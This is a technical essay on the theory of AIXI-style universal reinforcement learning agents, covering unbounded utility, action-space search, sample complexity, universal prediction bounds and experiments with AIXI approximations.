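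- Every computable environment has a positive prior probability.
- From an environment's program, one can compute a positive lower bound on that probability.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts.
- Utility is computably unbounded from above. This means that a program can certify, from the beginning of some sequence, that its utility will reach at least a certain amount, and that the certified amounts have no limit among sequences that continue the agent's history.

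Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either $+\infty$ or undefined. It is always undefined if utility is also computably unbounded from below. The paper's abstract says that expected utility is undefined for any unbounded utility function, which is slightly more than the theorem proves.

The proof looks for environments whose utility is too high for their complexity. Consider an environment that ignores the agent's actions, repeats the percepts received so far, and then delivers a sequence with a utility of at least $2^j$. Its program consists of a fixed part of $c$ bits and a description of $j$, which takes about $2\log_2 j$ bits. With AIXI's weights, its contribution to the expected utility is at least of the order of

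$$2^j\cdot 2^{-c-2\log_2 j}=\frac{2^j}{2^c\,j^2}.$$

This grows without limit as $j$ increases, so the sum over all environments has no finite value.

De Blanc also had to cover priors whose weights fall much faster than AIXI's, so he used a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs before it halts. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the reciprocal of the computable lower bound on an environment's probability. Each time it exceeds this reciprocal, the product of utility and probability is at least 1, and a series with infinitely many such terms can't have a finite sum.

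Experience doesn't help the agent, because these environments assign probability 1 to its history, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability. Choosing another policy doesn't help either, because the agent's actions don't affect these environments, which contribute the same large terms to every policy.

The theorem can apply to an immortal agent even if its percepts are single bits. For example, let its utility be the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if no zero ever comes. This function is discontinuous at the sequence of all ones, so it does not meet Wyeth and Hutter's conditions. The theorem does not affect AIXI under Assumption 6, where total reward never exceeds $m\,r_{\max}$, but it does make the bound on rewards harder to drop than the finiteness of $E$.

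In his abstract, de Blanc mentions "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption" but doesn't name it. He probably meant the assumption that utility depends only on percepts, which he later called perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper. He compared it to assuming that people care about how they perceive their family and friends, rather than about the people themselves. The theorem doesn't apply to a utility function that depends directly on the world, though the function's expectations may still diverge.

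De Blanc suggested three other ways to avoid the problem: a smaller class of environments, an uncomputable utility function, or a bounded one, which he thought might be the simplest. His example of an uncomputable function was the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he wrote, has a finite expectation. This is correct for his illustrative prior, in which program number $i$ has a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$, but not for AIXI's weights. An environment that spells out the number $n$ and then sends only zeros has a complexity of at most about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$. It therefore contributes at least of the order of $1/(n\log n)$ to the expectation, and the sum over all $n$ is infinite.

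*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a later unfinished note, assumes that a Turing machine implements the universe and argues that the same divergence follows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* replies that unbounded utility is acceptable if extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. This works if the prior can be chosen to suit the utility function, but the universal mixture does not allow that choice, because its dominance property sets a minimum weight for every computable environment.

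A bound on utility makes the expectations finite, but very unlikely hypotheses may still dominate them. Suppose $r_{\max}$ is $2^{100}$ and ordinary rewards are around 1. A hypothesis with a weight of only $2^{-90}$ that predicts the maximum reward for some action then adds 1,024 to the value of that action. The agent may take that action regardless of what it has learned about ordinary rewards.

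### Whether the interface biases the agent

Someone has to choose $A$ and $E$ before AIXI can act, and the choice might favour some behaviours over others. Hutter expected no bias if the sets are "sufficiently large and simple", such as all strings of length $2^{16}$. He thought the set of all natural numbers would be ideal, but noted that this would first require a proof that the maxima exist. In general they do not, because if each action $n$ has reward $1-1/n$, no action has the highest reward.

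Large sets are useful because they can encode any smaller interface. For instance, a few of the strings can stand for chess moves, and the environment can ignore the rest. In 2003 Hutter wrote that strings of length $2^{32}$ would be enough for every need. But a larger interface gives the agent more to learn and more actions to search through. An agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor also has to learn to see and draw.

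Simplicity matters because a complicated set can contain information about the task. In the OnlyOne environments, where a single action earns 1, a designer who knows the answer could offer the agent just that action and one other. The agent would then need at most two tries. A short program can translate between two simple interfaces. If that program is $c$ bits long, switching interfaces changes an environment's complexity by at most about $c$ bits and its weight by a factor of at most about $2^c$.

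The universal prior depends on the choice of universal computer in a similar way. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes the reply that different priors of this kind converge as data accumulate. This is reassuring for prediction, because $c$ more bits of complexity raise the bound on total squared error by only about $0.35\,c$. A constant factor can matter much more for an agent that acts. In HeavenHell, a one-bit difference between the two programs decided the first press and therefore all $m$ rewards. A change of interface could reverse that difference, and data that arrive after the first press come too late to change the rewards.

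## Too many actions to try

A finite set of actions always has a best member, but the agent may not live long enough to find it. Hutter's OnlyOne environments are an extreme case. A single action $a^*$ earns reward 1, all others earn 0, and the reward is the agent's only percept.

### The search in OnlyOne

Hutter lets $a^*$ be any action whose complexity $K(a^*)$ is $\log_2|A|$, rounded down. There are $N$ of these typical actions, where $N$ is of the order of $|A|$. He leaves out simple actions because a policy could try those first. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs have at most $k$ bits, so a policy that tries actions in order of increasing complexity would reach a simple one, such as an all-white picture, almost at once.

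Until the agent takes $a^*$, every percept is 0, so a deterministic policy tries actions in the same order whichever one is correct. In its first $N-1$ cycles it tests at most $N-1$ actions, so at least one candidate remains. In the environment where that candidate is correct, the agent has made $N-1$ errors. If any action may be correct, the worst case is $|A|-1$ errors. Trying the actions in random order only lowers the average number of errors to half of that.

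The environment's rule consists of a short fixed part and a description of $a^*$. So $K(\mu)$ is about $\log_2|A|$ plus a constant, and the number of errors is on the order of $2^{K(\mu)}$.

At one try a second, searching $2^{20}$ actions (about a million) takes at most about 12 days. That is 0.02% of a life of $2^{32}$ cycles, so the bound is useful. Searching $2^{65536}$ actions takes about $6\times10^{19720}$ years in the worst case. A trillion tries a second would reduce the exponent only to 19,708.

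An upper bound of $2^{65536}$ errors is vacuous for an agent that lives for $2^{32}$ cycles. The same holds at any age $t$ far below $|A|$. A better proof would not help, because the lower bound is informative. The agent tests at most $2^{32}$ actions in its lifetime, and if $a^*$ is not among them, it never earns a reward.

### Why the same bound doesn't limit prediction

Hutter's weak error bound for AIXI on noiseless sequences is also of the order of $2^{K(\mu)}$. He argued that each wrong prediction eliminates at least one program no longer than about $K(\mu)$, and that at most about $2^{K(\mu)}$ such programs exist. The argument covers only a version of AIXI that maximises the next reward. Hutter suspected that the true number of errors was proportional to $K(\mu)$, partly because he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI made more errors than that.

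For acting in general, OnlyOne rules out such an improvement. Suppose some policy made at most $f(K(\mu))$ errors in every deterministic environment. With actions of $k$ bits, OnlyOne contains environments of complexity about $k$ in which the policy makes about $2^k$ errors, so $f$ has to grow exponentially. The universal predictor, however, has an error bound proportional to $K(\mu)$ when there is no noise. Hutter concluded that useful bounds for acting must depend on other properties of the environment besides its complexity, or apply only to restricted classes. He did not count this against AIXI, since no agent without a bias towards the right action could do better.

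The difference comes from the feedback. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, illustrate it with a sequence that repeats one symbol from a huge alphabet forever. A predictor that sees the sequence knows the symbol after one cycle, but an agent that learns only whether its guess was right may have to try every symbol in the alphabet.

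Picking out one of $2^{20}$ actions takes 20 bits of information. The first failed try excludes one action, which provides 1.4 millionths of a bit. By contrast, when the universal predictor makes an error on a binary sequence, the next bit rules out programs that held at least half of its remaining weight.

### Early percepts that contain the answer

Hutter saw a way to make even a bound like $2^{K(\mu)}$ useful. Suppose that the percepts before cycle $t$ contain a lot of information about $\mu$, in any code whatever. The conditional complexity $K(\mu\mid e_{<t})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the rule of $\mu$ when it has those percepts as input. Hutter argued that if a theorem limits the errors from the first cycle on to about $2^{K(\mu)}$, then the errors from cycle $t$ on should number at most about

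$$2^{K(\mu\mid e_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the first percept in OnlyOne also includes a picture of $a^*$, with all its 65,536 bits. Given this picture, a program for the environment only has to specify that the action in the picture earns the reward. If that takes 10 bits, the bound falls from $2^{65536}$ tries to $2^{10}$, which take 17 minutes.

The agent still needs some tries because it doesn't know how the picture relates to the correct action, which might be the same picture upside down or with black and white exchanged. A suitable policy tries the actions in order of increasing complexity given the picture. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ actions have a conditional complexity of at most $k$, so this policy finds $a^*$ within $2^{K(a^*\mid e_1)+1}$ tries. This still takes too many tries if the picture is encrypted with a random 128-bit key that the percepts never reveal. Since $a^*$ itself looks random,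 the agent can check a decryption only by trying it and seeing the reward, and there are $2^{128}$ keys to test.

That policy proves that an agent can profit from the picture, but not that AIXI does. For prediction, Chernov and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. After a history $x$ of $l$ symbols, the total future error of the universal predictor is at most about

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2.$$

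One example is a random colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels that repeats forever. Its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, so the older bound allows millions of errors. The new bound allows only a small constant number of errors after the predictor has seen the picture.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists the corresponding step for acting as unsolved. The argument requires AIXI's weight for an environment $\nu$ to become about $2^{-K(\nu\mid\text{history})}$ as the history grows, but this isn't true in general with the initial weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Hutter suggested it might hold if essentially equal environments were grouped together.

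The term $K(l)$ is a further obstacle. It adds a few errors in prediction, but Chernov and colleagues warn that it multiplies them in an exponential bound. For most histories of about $2^{24}$ cycles, $K(l)$ is at least about 24 bits, which gives a factor of about $2^{24}$. At one error a second, that is 194 days of errors, even if the percepts have already revealed everything.

Hutter used the same reasoning, informally, to explain why examples speed up learning. Suppose an agent has to learn the names of objects. The environment shows it correct pairs of objects and names, sometimes shows an object without its name, and rewards the agent for supplying the right one. The agent can learn the names from the pairs alone, so it needs the rewards only to learn that it should fill in the missing name, which takes a few bits. Without examples, all the information about the names must come from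 the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and far less at the start, when nearly every answer earns 0.

More finely graded rewards can also shorten the search. If the reward in OnlyOne were the share of an action's bits that match $a^*$, the agent could change one bit at a time and keep each change that raised the reward. It would find all 65,536 bits in about 18 hours.

### Counting candidate environments

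The number of actions matters in OnlyOne because it equals the number of environments the agent has to tell apart. Some theorems use that number directly. They assume that the true environment is one of $N$ arbitrary candidates.

If the candidates are deterministic, a simple method works, which Sunehag and Hutter (2012) describe in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. The agent picks the candidate in which it could achieve the highest value and follows the best policy for it. When a percept contradicts that candidate, the agent picks again from those that still fit the history. If no contradiction ever comes, the agent earns the value it hoped for, which is at least the best value in the true environment. It can therefore fall short by more than $\varepsilon$ only during the run-up to a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one candidate. The number of cycles in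 which it falls short is at most

$$N\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

where a reward $k$ cycles away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size. The factor after $N$ is an effective horizon, the number of future cycles that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's value.

With noise, a wrong candidate may never contradict the history outright. The agent can't count how often each percept follows a given history either, because no history occurs twice. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with an algorithm named MERL, which tests candidates by the total reward they lead the agent to expect:

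1. Among the best policies for the remaining candidates, MERL looks for the one whose value differs most between two candidates.
2. If the difference exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for an effective horizon and compares the reward it collects with the expected reward under each of the two.
3. It discards a candidate when the accumulated discrepancies are too large to be chance.
4. If the difference is $\varepsilon/4$ or less, it takes one action from the best policy for any remaining candidate. The true environment is almost certainly still on the list, so that policy is nearly optimal there too.

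The sample complexity of a policy is the number of cycles in which its value falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$, as a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ in every candidate. For MERL it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. This is nearly linear in $N$, and Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their counterexample is a noisy relative of OnlyOne. The agent chooses among $N$ actions, and in candidate number $k$ only action $k$ has a slightly raised chance of leading to a good state. Every algorithm then needs at least of the order of $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac1\delta$ cycles.

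For $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100. If the agent may fall short by $\varepsilon=1$, the factor $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles is long enough for about 4,300 candidates. But the constants in the proof include a factor of $2^{16}$, so the proven upper bound is vacuous for this agent even with two candidates.

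Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ environments have Kolmogorov complexity at most $k$ bits. An agent that knows only that its environment is one of these may face about $2^k$ candidates, so a bound linear in $N$ becomes exponential in $k$, as in OnlyOne. The 4,300 candidates correspond to about 12 bits.

Both bounds describe the worst case, in which evidence about one candidate gives no information about the rest. Often, though, the same evidence counts for or against many candidates at once, as when an agent learns about one state of a Markov decision process. Lattimore and colleagues point out that for such processes with $|S|$ states their bound is exponential in $|S|$, although the true dependence is at most quadratic. MERL can also miss such evidence, because its test uses only rewards. If each candidate in OnlyOne begins with a picture of its own correct action, Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards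 all the wrong candidates after one percept, while MERL still has to test them by trying their actions.

An infinite class can have a finite bound if it is compact. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. If a class is compact, finitely many groups cover it, each made up of environments within $\varepsilon$ of a central one. A modified MERL tests the groups instead of single environments, and $N$ becomes the number of groups. Suppose left always gives a reward of 1/2 and right gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. There are infinitely many possible probabilities, but with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$ about 50 groups cover them all.

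Without compactness there may be no finite bound, even with two actions. Let left always pay 1/2, and let right pay 0 before some unknown cycle $n$ and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. An agent that eventually stops pressing right makes infinitely many errors if $n$ comes after its last press. An agent that never stops makes infinitely many errors if right never pays. All these environments are computable, and Lattimore and colleagues give the class of all computable environments as one for which no finite bound exists. (Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity ignores what the agent has already lost in a trap.)

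### Splitting an action into binary choices

The size of $A$ causes the trouble in OnlyOne, so one might try to make $A$ smaller by sending each action bit by bit. Majeed and Hutter (2020) worked this out in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*.

Majeed and Hutter give every action a code of $d=\log_2|A|$ bits, adding duplicate actions if $|A|$ is not a power of two. After each of the first $d-1$ bits, a buffer between the agent and the environment returns a reward of 0 and repeats the last observation. After the final bit, the buffer passes the complete action to the environment and returns the real percept. The discount factor becomes $\lambda=\gamma^{1/d}$, so that $d$ bits discount the future as much as one action did before. They prove that a policy within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best in the binary version is within $\varepsilon$ of the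 best in the original.

The agent now has two options at each step instead of $|A|$, but it has to plan further ahead. With $2^{20}$ actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon $1/(1-\lambda)$ grows from 100 cycles to about 2,000.

The main gain is in a method of Hutter's, extreme state aggregation, which treats two histories as the same state if every action has nearly the same optimal value after both. A state is then a list of $|A|$ rounded values, and the number of possible lists is exponential in $|A|$. In the binary version each list has only two entries. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the number of states changes as follows:

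$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{4\,\lceil 1-\gamma+\log_2|A|\rceil^6}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

For $2^{20}$ actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the old bound has 6.6 million digits and the new one is about $3.5\times10^{20}$. Even with $2^{65536}$ actions, the new bound is only about $3\times10^{41}$. The new bound is much smaller than the old one, but it is still far more states than an agent could visit in $2^{32}$ cycles. Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that it remains very large for any reasonable $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$.

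None of this shortens the search in OnlyOne. Suppose there are four actions with the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and 10 is correct. If the agent sends 1, the buffer returns 0, as it would have after a 0. If the agent then sends another 1, it again receives 0 and has excluded only the code 11. To halve the number of candidates with each bit, the agent would need to learn after each bit whether that bit was right, but the environment does not react until the code is complete. With $2^{20}$ actions there are still up to $2^{20}-1$ wrong codes to try, and each now takes 20 cycles. At one bit per second, the search can take eight months instead of 12 days.

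Encoding actions as bits can move the difficulty from the actions to the states. In a Markov decision process, the current state must include the bits that the agent has already sent, because otherwise it would not determine what happens next. OnlyOne has one state and $2^{20}$ actions in its original form, and $2^{20}-1$ states and two actions in its binary form. The factor $|S|^2|A|$ in the error bound for optimistic agents in Markov decision processes therefore rises from $2^{20}$ to about $2^{41}$.

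Extreme state aggregation avoids this growth, since it can merge all the partial codes that already contain a wrong bit. But Majeed and Hutter prove only that a small set of states exists for each environment, and they take the grouping of histories as given. In OnlyOne the right grouping depends on $a^*$, so an agent that could construct it would already know which action to take.

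## Percepts that almost never repeat

A wide interface has more possible percepts than the agent can ever see and more actions than it can try. The inputs of such an agent can be called sparse in the sense that few of the possible percepts ever occur, which is what $m\ll|A\times E|$ means in Hutter's chain of size assumptions. "Sparse" can also mean that few percepts carry a reward or any useful information. Neither property implies the other. A camera in a busy street may never deliver the same picture twice, yet the agent can learn something from every picture. A game that shows only a 0 until the player wins delivers the same percept almost all the time.

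### Counting visits to states

Many learning algorithms keep a table with one row for each combination of a state and an action. Whenever the agent takes that action in that state, the algorithm records the reward and the next state. After 100 visits, the recorded frequency of an outcome is typically within about 0.05 of its probability. After one visit, the frequency is nearly useless as an estimate, and before the first visit the row is empty.

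In Hutter's model the state is the whole history, which only grows, so no row ever gets a second entry. Hutter writes in his lecture slides, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" Using only the latest picture as the state hardly helps if the camera is noisy. If 100 of its pixels flicker at random, there are $2^{100}$ equally likely patterns. A life of $2^{32}$ cycles contains about $2^{63}$ pairs of pictures, each matching with a probability of at most $2^{-100}$. The chance that any picture ever repeats is therefore below $2^{-37}$, or less than one in 100 billion.

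An optimistic agent assumes the best about whatever it has not tried. In a new state it has tried none of the actions, so they all look equally good. When percepts almost never repeat, its choices are therefore as arbitrary after 136 years as on the first day.

The error bound for optimistic agents in finite Markov decision processes contains the factor $|S|^2|A|$. This is the number of probabilities in the transition table, which has $|S||A|$ rows with one probability for each possible next state. An extra black-and-white pixel doubles $|S|$ and so quadruples the bound. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, and with constants and logarithms left out, a life of $2^{32}$ cycles exceeds the bound for at most 46 states, fewer than the 64 that six pixels can show. A bound proportional to $|S|$ would allow about 2,100 states, enough for 11 pixels.

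In 2003 Hutter wrote that reinforcement learning succeeds if the state space is small, or if generalisation makes it effectively small by treating similar states alike. But he saw no obvious measure of similarity that would suit every environment.

### How a mixture learns without repetition

The universal mixture does not need a measure of similarity, because it compares programs rather than states. Suppose the percept in cycle $t$ is the number $t$, written with 40 binary digits. No percept repeats within $2^{32}$ cycles, so a table of visits is useless, but a short program of, say, 100 bits prints the whole sequence.

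That program alone guarantees that the mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, however long the sequence is. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to each percept in turn, so it falls by at least half whenever the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less. That can happen at most 100 times. In all other cycles, the mixture gives the correct percept a probability above 1/2.

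The general bound extends this argument to noisy environments. Solomonoff proved it in 1978 for sequences of bits, and Hutter proved it for any finite set of symbols in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. The extension took some work because, when a symbol such as a picture is written as a string of bits, the predictor has to predict the whole string before it sees any of the bits.

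The proof measures how far $\xi$ is from $\mu$ in cycle $t$ by their relative entropy,

$$D_t=\sum_{e\in E}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

This is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the next percept's probability under $\mu$ to its probability under $\xi$. It is zero if $\mu$ and $\xi$ agree and positive otherwise. The proof then has two steps.

In the first step, Hutter adds up the relative entropies of all cycles. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the probabilities of the single percepts multiply to the probability of the whole sequence. Therefore

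$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[D_t]=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)}{\xi(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}=\ln 2\cdot K(\mu).$$

The inequality follows from dominance, since $\xi$ is at least $w(\mu)$ times $\mu$. The last equality uses the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and leaves out a constant.

In the second step, he shows that the squared error in a cycle is at most $D_t$. He divides the percepts into those to which $\mu$ gives more probability than $\xi$ and all the rest. Let $d_t$ be the total excess in the first group, which equals the total deficit in the second. Within each group, the sum of the squared differences is at most the square of their sum, so the two groups together contribute at most $2d_t^2$. Merging the percepts of each group into a single outcome cannot increase the relative entropy, and for two outcomes a standard inequality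 shows that the relative entropy is at least $2d_t^2$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e\in E}\big(\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)^2\right]\le\ln 2\cdot K(\mu).$$

The bound does not depend on the size of $E$, because the second step reduces any number of percepts to two outcomes. (Counting only the percept that actually occurs halves the bound, giving the earlier figure of about 350 for rules of 1,000 bits.) Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, extended the result to agents. He called the actions "pure spectators" in this proof because they appear only as conditions. The bound holds only along the agent's actual history.

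The same method bounds the number of wrong guesses. If the true environment is one of $N$ deterministic candidates with equal weights, the predictor makes at most $2\ln N$ errors, and Hutter notes that some classes force at least $\log_2 N$. With $2^{20}$ candidates, the predictor makes at most 27 errors, and in some cases at least 20. By contrast, an agent that has to find the one rewarded action among $2^{20}$ may need about a million tries.

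### What the bound guarantees

Suppose the rules of the environment take a million bits to describe. The total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 693,000. Averaged over the first $2^{24}$ cycles, this bound is 0.04 per cycle, and over $2^{32}$ cycles it is 0.00016. The squared error in one cycle can be at most 2, which happens if $\xi$ and $\mu$ assign probability 1 to different percepts. The bound therefore allows about 347,000 completely wrong predictions, so at one cycle per second it becomes informative only after the first four days of the agent's life.

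However, squared error is a weak measure when percepts contain many random bits. Suppose 100 pixels flicker at random and one more pixel is always white. A predictor that gave probability 1 to this pixel being black would be wrong in every cycle. But $\mu$ and the predictor would each spread their probability evenly over a different set of $2^{100}$ pictures, so the squared error would be only $2^{-99}$.

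The proof also yields a bound on $d_t$, the largest difference between $\xi$ and $\mu$ in the probability of any event, such as a certain pixel being white. Since $2d_t^2\le D_t$, the expected sum of $d_t^2$ over all cycles is at most $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, again about 347,000 for rules of a million bits. The root-mean-square value of $d_t$ is therefore at most 0.14 over the first $2^{24}$ cycles and 0.009 over the whole life. This guarantee is useful for an agent with a camera, and it holds even if no picture ever repeats.

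### Short rules and noisy data

All these numbers depend on $K(\mu)$, so the important premise is that the rules of the environment are far more compressible than the data. Hutter expected a realistic agent to deal with imperfect humans or with quantum and chaotic effects, which make the complexity of the percepts grow in proportion to $\ell t$, so he did not assume that the data are compressible. If a tenth of the bits are noise, the agent and the environment have exchanged about 110 billion incompressible bits by cycle $2^{24}$, though the rules that generate them may take only a million bits.

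Noise adds little to $K(\mu)$ because a program for $\mu$ only has to give the probabilities. "Toss a fair coin in every cycle" is a short rule, although a record of the tosses has no short description. But the program has to include random details that stay fixed. If the agent can return to a wall with a random pattern of a billion bits and find it unchanged, the pattern raises $K(\mu)$ by about a billion.

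Hutter stated the premise as $K(\mu)\ll\ell t$, which compares the bits in the rules with the bits in the data. For the bound to be useful by cycle $t$, the rules must meet the stricter condition $K(\mu)\ll t$. Suppose the rules take $2^{32}$ bits, which is 1/256 of the $2^{40}$ bits exchanged by cycle $2^{24}$. At one cycle a second, the bound then allows 47 years of completely wrong predictions. The agent might learn much faster, though the bound does not guarantee it. If half the bits in each action-percept pair belong to the percept, the agent receives $2^{32}$ bits in 36 hours, and one surprising picture can provide thousands of bits of information about the rules while counting as a single error.

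Hutter also allowed for worlds in which new aspects keep appearing, so that the complexity of the rules needed up to cycle $t$ grows without limit. If a new bit of rules becomes relevant every 100 cycles, the bound on the squared error settles at about 0.007 per cycle. The average error still goes to zero if the complexity grows more slowly than $t$.

Short rules are enough for AIXI because it can compute without limit. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are part of the world they have to predict. Each agent is a finite automaton running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules fit into a few lines, so with a simple starting pattern $K(\mu)$ is small and Hutter's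 premise holds. But the agent occupies finitely many cells of an infinite grid. *The World Is Bigger!* proves that the agent's capacity is limited by its number of internal cells, and that it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

This limits what the prediction bound means for a real agent. The agent may have to simulate more cells than it contains to predict its next percept from the rules, in which case it has to use cruder rules and keep revising them. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that seeks "interactivity" (roughly, behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's own past) becomes suboptimal if it stops learning. The theorem does not cover agents that maximise reward.

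### Rare rewards

The prediction bound weights every cycle equally, so it offers less protection if only a few cycles matter. Suppose one cycle in 1,000 decides the agent's rewards. The first $2^{24}$ cycles contain about 16,800 of these decisive cycles. If the rules are a million bits long, the predictor could be completely wrong in all of them without violating the bound. Over the full $2^{32}$ cycles, it could be completely wrong in at most 8% of the decisive cycles.

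Rare rewards do less harm if ordinary percepts carry the information the agent needs. In Hutter's example of supervised learning, the agent sees correct pairs of objects and names and earns rewards for filling in missing names. Hutter calls the set of all correct pairs the relation $R$.

Say there are 1,000 objects, each with a random 20-bit name, so that $K(R)$ is about 20,000 bits. A program that does not contain $R$ needs about 30 bits to describe each example, 10 for the object and 20 for the name. A program that contains $R$ uses 20,000 bits once and then only 10 bits per example. After 10,000 examples, the program without $R$ has used about 300,000 bits and the program with $R$ about 120,000, so the program with $R$ gets far more weight in the mixture. This happens whether or not the agent has received any rewards.

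The agent then has to learn only a short extra program from the rewards. This program looks up the object's name in $R$ and outputs it, and its length does not depend on the size of $R$.

Without examples, containing $R$ does not help a program predict the percepts, so the agent has to learn all 20,000 bits from the rewards. Finding one name takes about half a million guesses on average, and finding all 1,000 takes about 17 years at one guess a second. An agent that sees each correct pair once, at one pair a second, has all the names after 17 minutes.

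If the environment rewards only one answer in 1,000, guessing all the names takes about 17,000 years, over a hundred times the agent's lifetime. With examples, only the search for the short extra program slows down. If that program is 10 bits long and the agent has to test about $2^{10}$ possibilities, it needs around a million cycles, or 12 days.

Hutter applied the same reasoning to chess. An agent that receives a reward only when it wins a game can learn in principle, but he thought it would probably learn too slowly to be useful in practice. He suggested first showing the agent example games, presented as pairs of a position and a sensible move, and then asking it for moves.

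Hutter offered the argument about AIXI as motivation, not as a theorem, and expected near-optimal behaviour only if the distribution of the examples satisfied a further condition that he left open. In April 2000 he had written that AIXI establishes supervised learning "within O(1) cycles", meaning a number of cycles that does not grow with the task but may still be large. The examples must also concern whatever earns the reward. A camera that shows the weather in detail provides millions of bits, but none help an agent whose task is to name objects.

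### Tests of AIXI approximations

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first practical approximation of AIXI. The approximation replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which predict each bit from a limited number of preceding bits. It also replaces the full expectimax calculation with random sampling of possible futures.

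*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) reports the agent's performance on nine small tasks. In every one, the agent matched or exceeded two competing learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Six of the tasks show how their interfaces compare with Hutter's chain:

| Task | Bits per pair (ℓ) | Possible codes for a pair | Cycles planned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 3 | 8 | 10 |
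| 4×4 grid | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 8 | 256 | 2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 34 million | 9 |
| Pacman with limited sight | 26 | 67 million | 4 |
| Hutter's agent | 65,536 | $2^{65536}$ | up to $2^{32}$ |

The paper describes running the agent for millions of cycles as reasonable. In the four smallest tasks, the agent would then meet the same pairs thousands of times, the opposite of Hutter's assumption. Pacman comes closest to fitting the chain, since its 67 million codes far outnumber a million cycles. But its designers had already reduced the game to 16 bits of observation, such as whether a wall is next to the agent or a ghost is in view. They thus supplied by hand the kind of similarity between states that Hutter could not find in general.

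The maze and the grid also test learning from percepts with little information. Every observation is identical, so the agent can learn only from its rewards and the actions it remembers. The agent can manage this because the goal is never more than a few steps away and even random moves soon reach it.

The method relies on repetition. A context tree counts how often a 0 or a 1 followed each recent string of bits, and combines the predictions from strings of different lengths. It can therefore learn even if whole histories never recur, as long as short strings do. The longest strings in these tests had 96 bits, which is less than four cycles of Pacman. For Hutter's agent, 96 bits would cover about 0.15% of a single pair. The supporting theorem is similarly limited, showing that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising in a countable class of ergodic environments whose next percept depends only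 on a fixed number of recent cycles. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* acknowledges that the argument isn't completely rigorous for the program it tested.

Newer tests have used smaller interfaces. *A Model-Free Universal AI* compares this approximation with AIQI-CTW, an agent that also uses context trees but predicts its own future reward instead of the next percepts, so it does not have to search through possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward in all three. To keep the running time manageable, the experimenters stopped the older agent after 10,000 cycles and, in the grid, let it sample only 40 futures per decision, compared with 500 in the original tests. They note that the older agent can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

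If these tasks used the original encoding, the widest interface had 8 bits. With 256 possible pairs and 10,000 cycles, each pair would occur at least 39 times on average, so the results provide no evidence about agents whose percepts almost never repeat. Genewein and colleagues still called the algorithms impractical in their June 2026 discussion of AIXI.

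## Mistakes that cannot be undone

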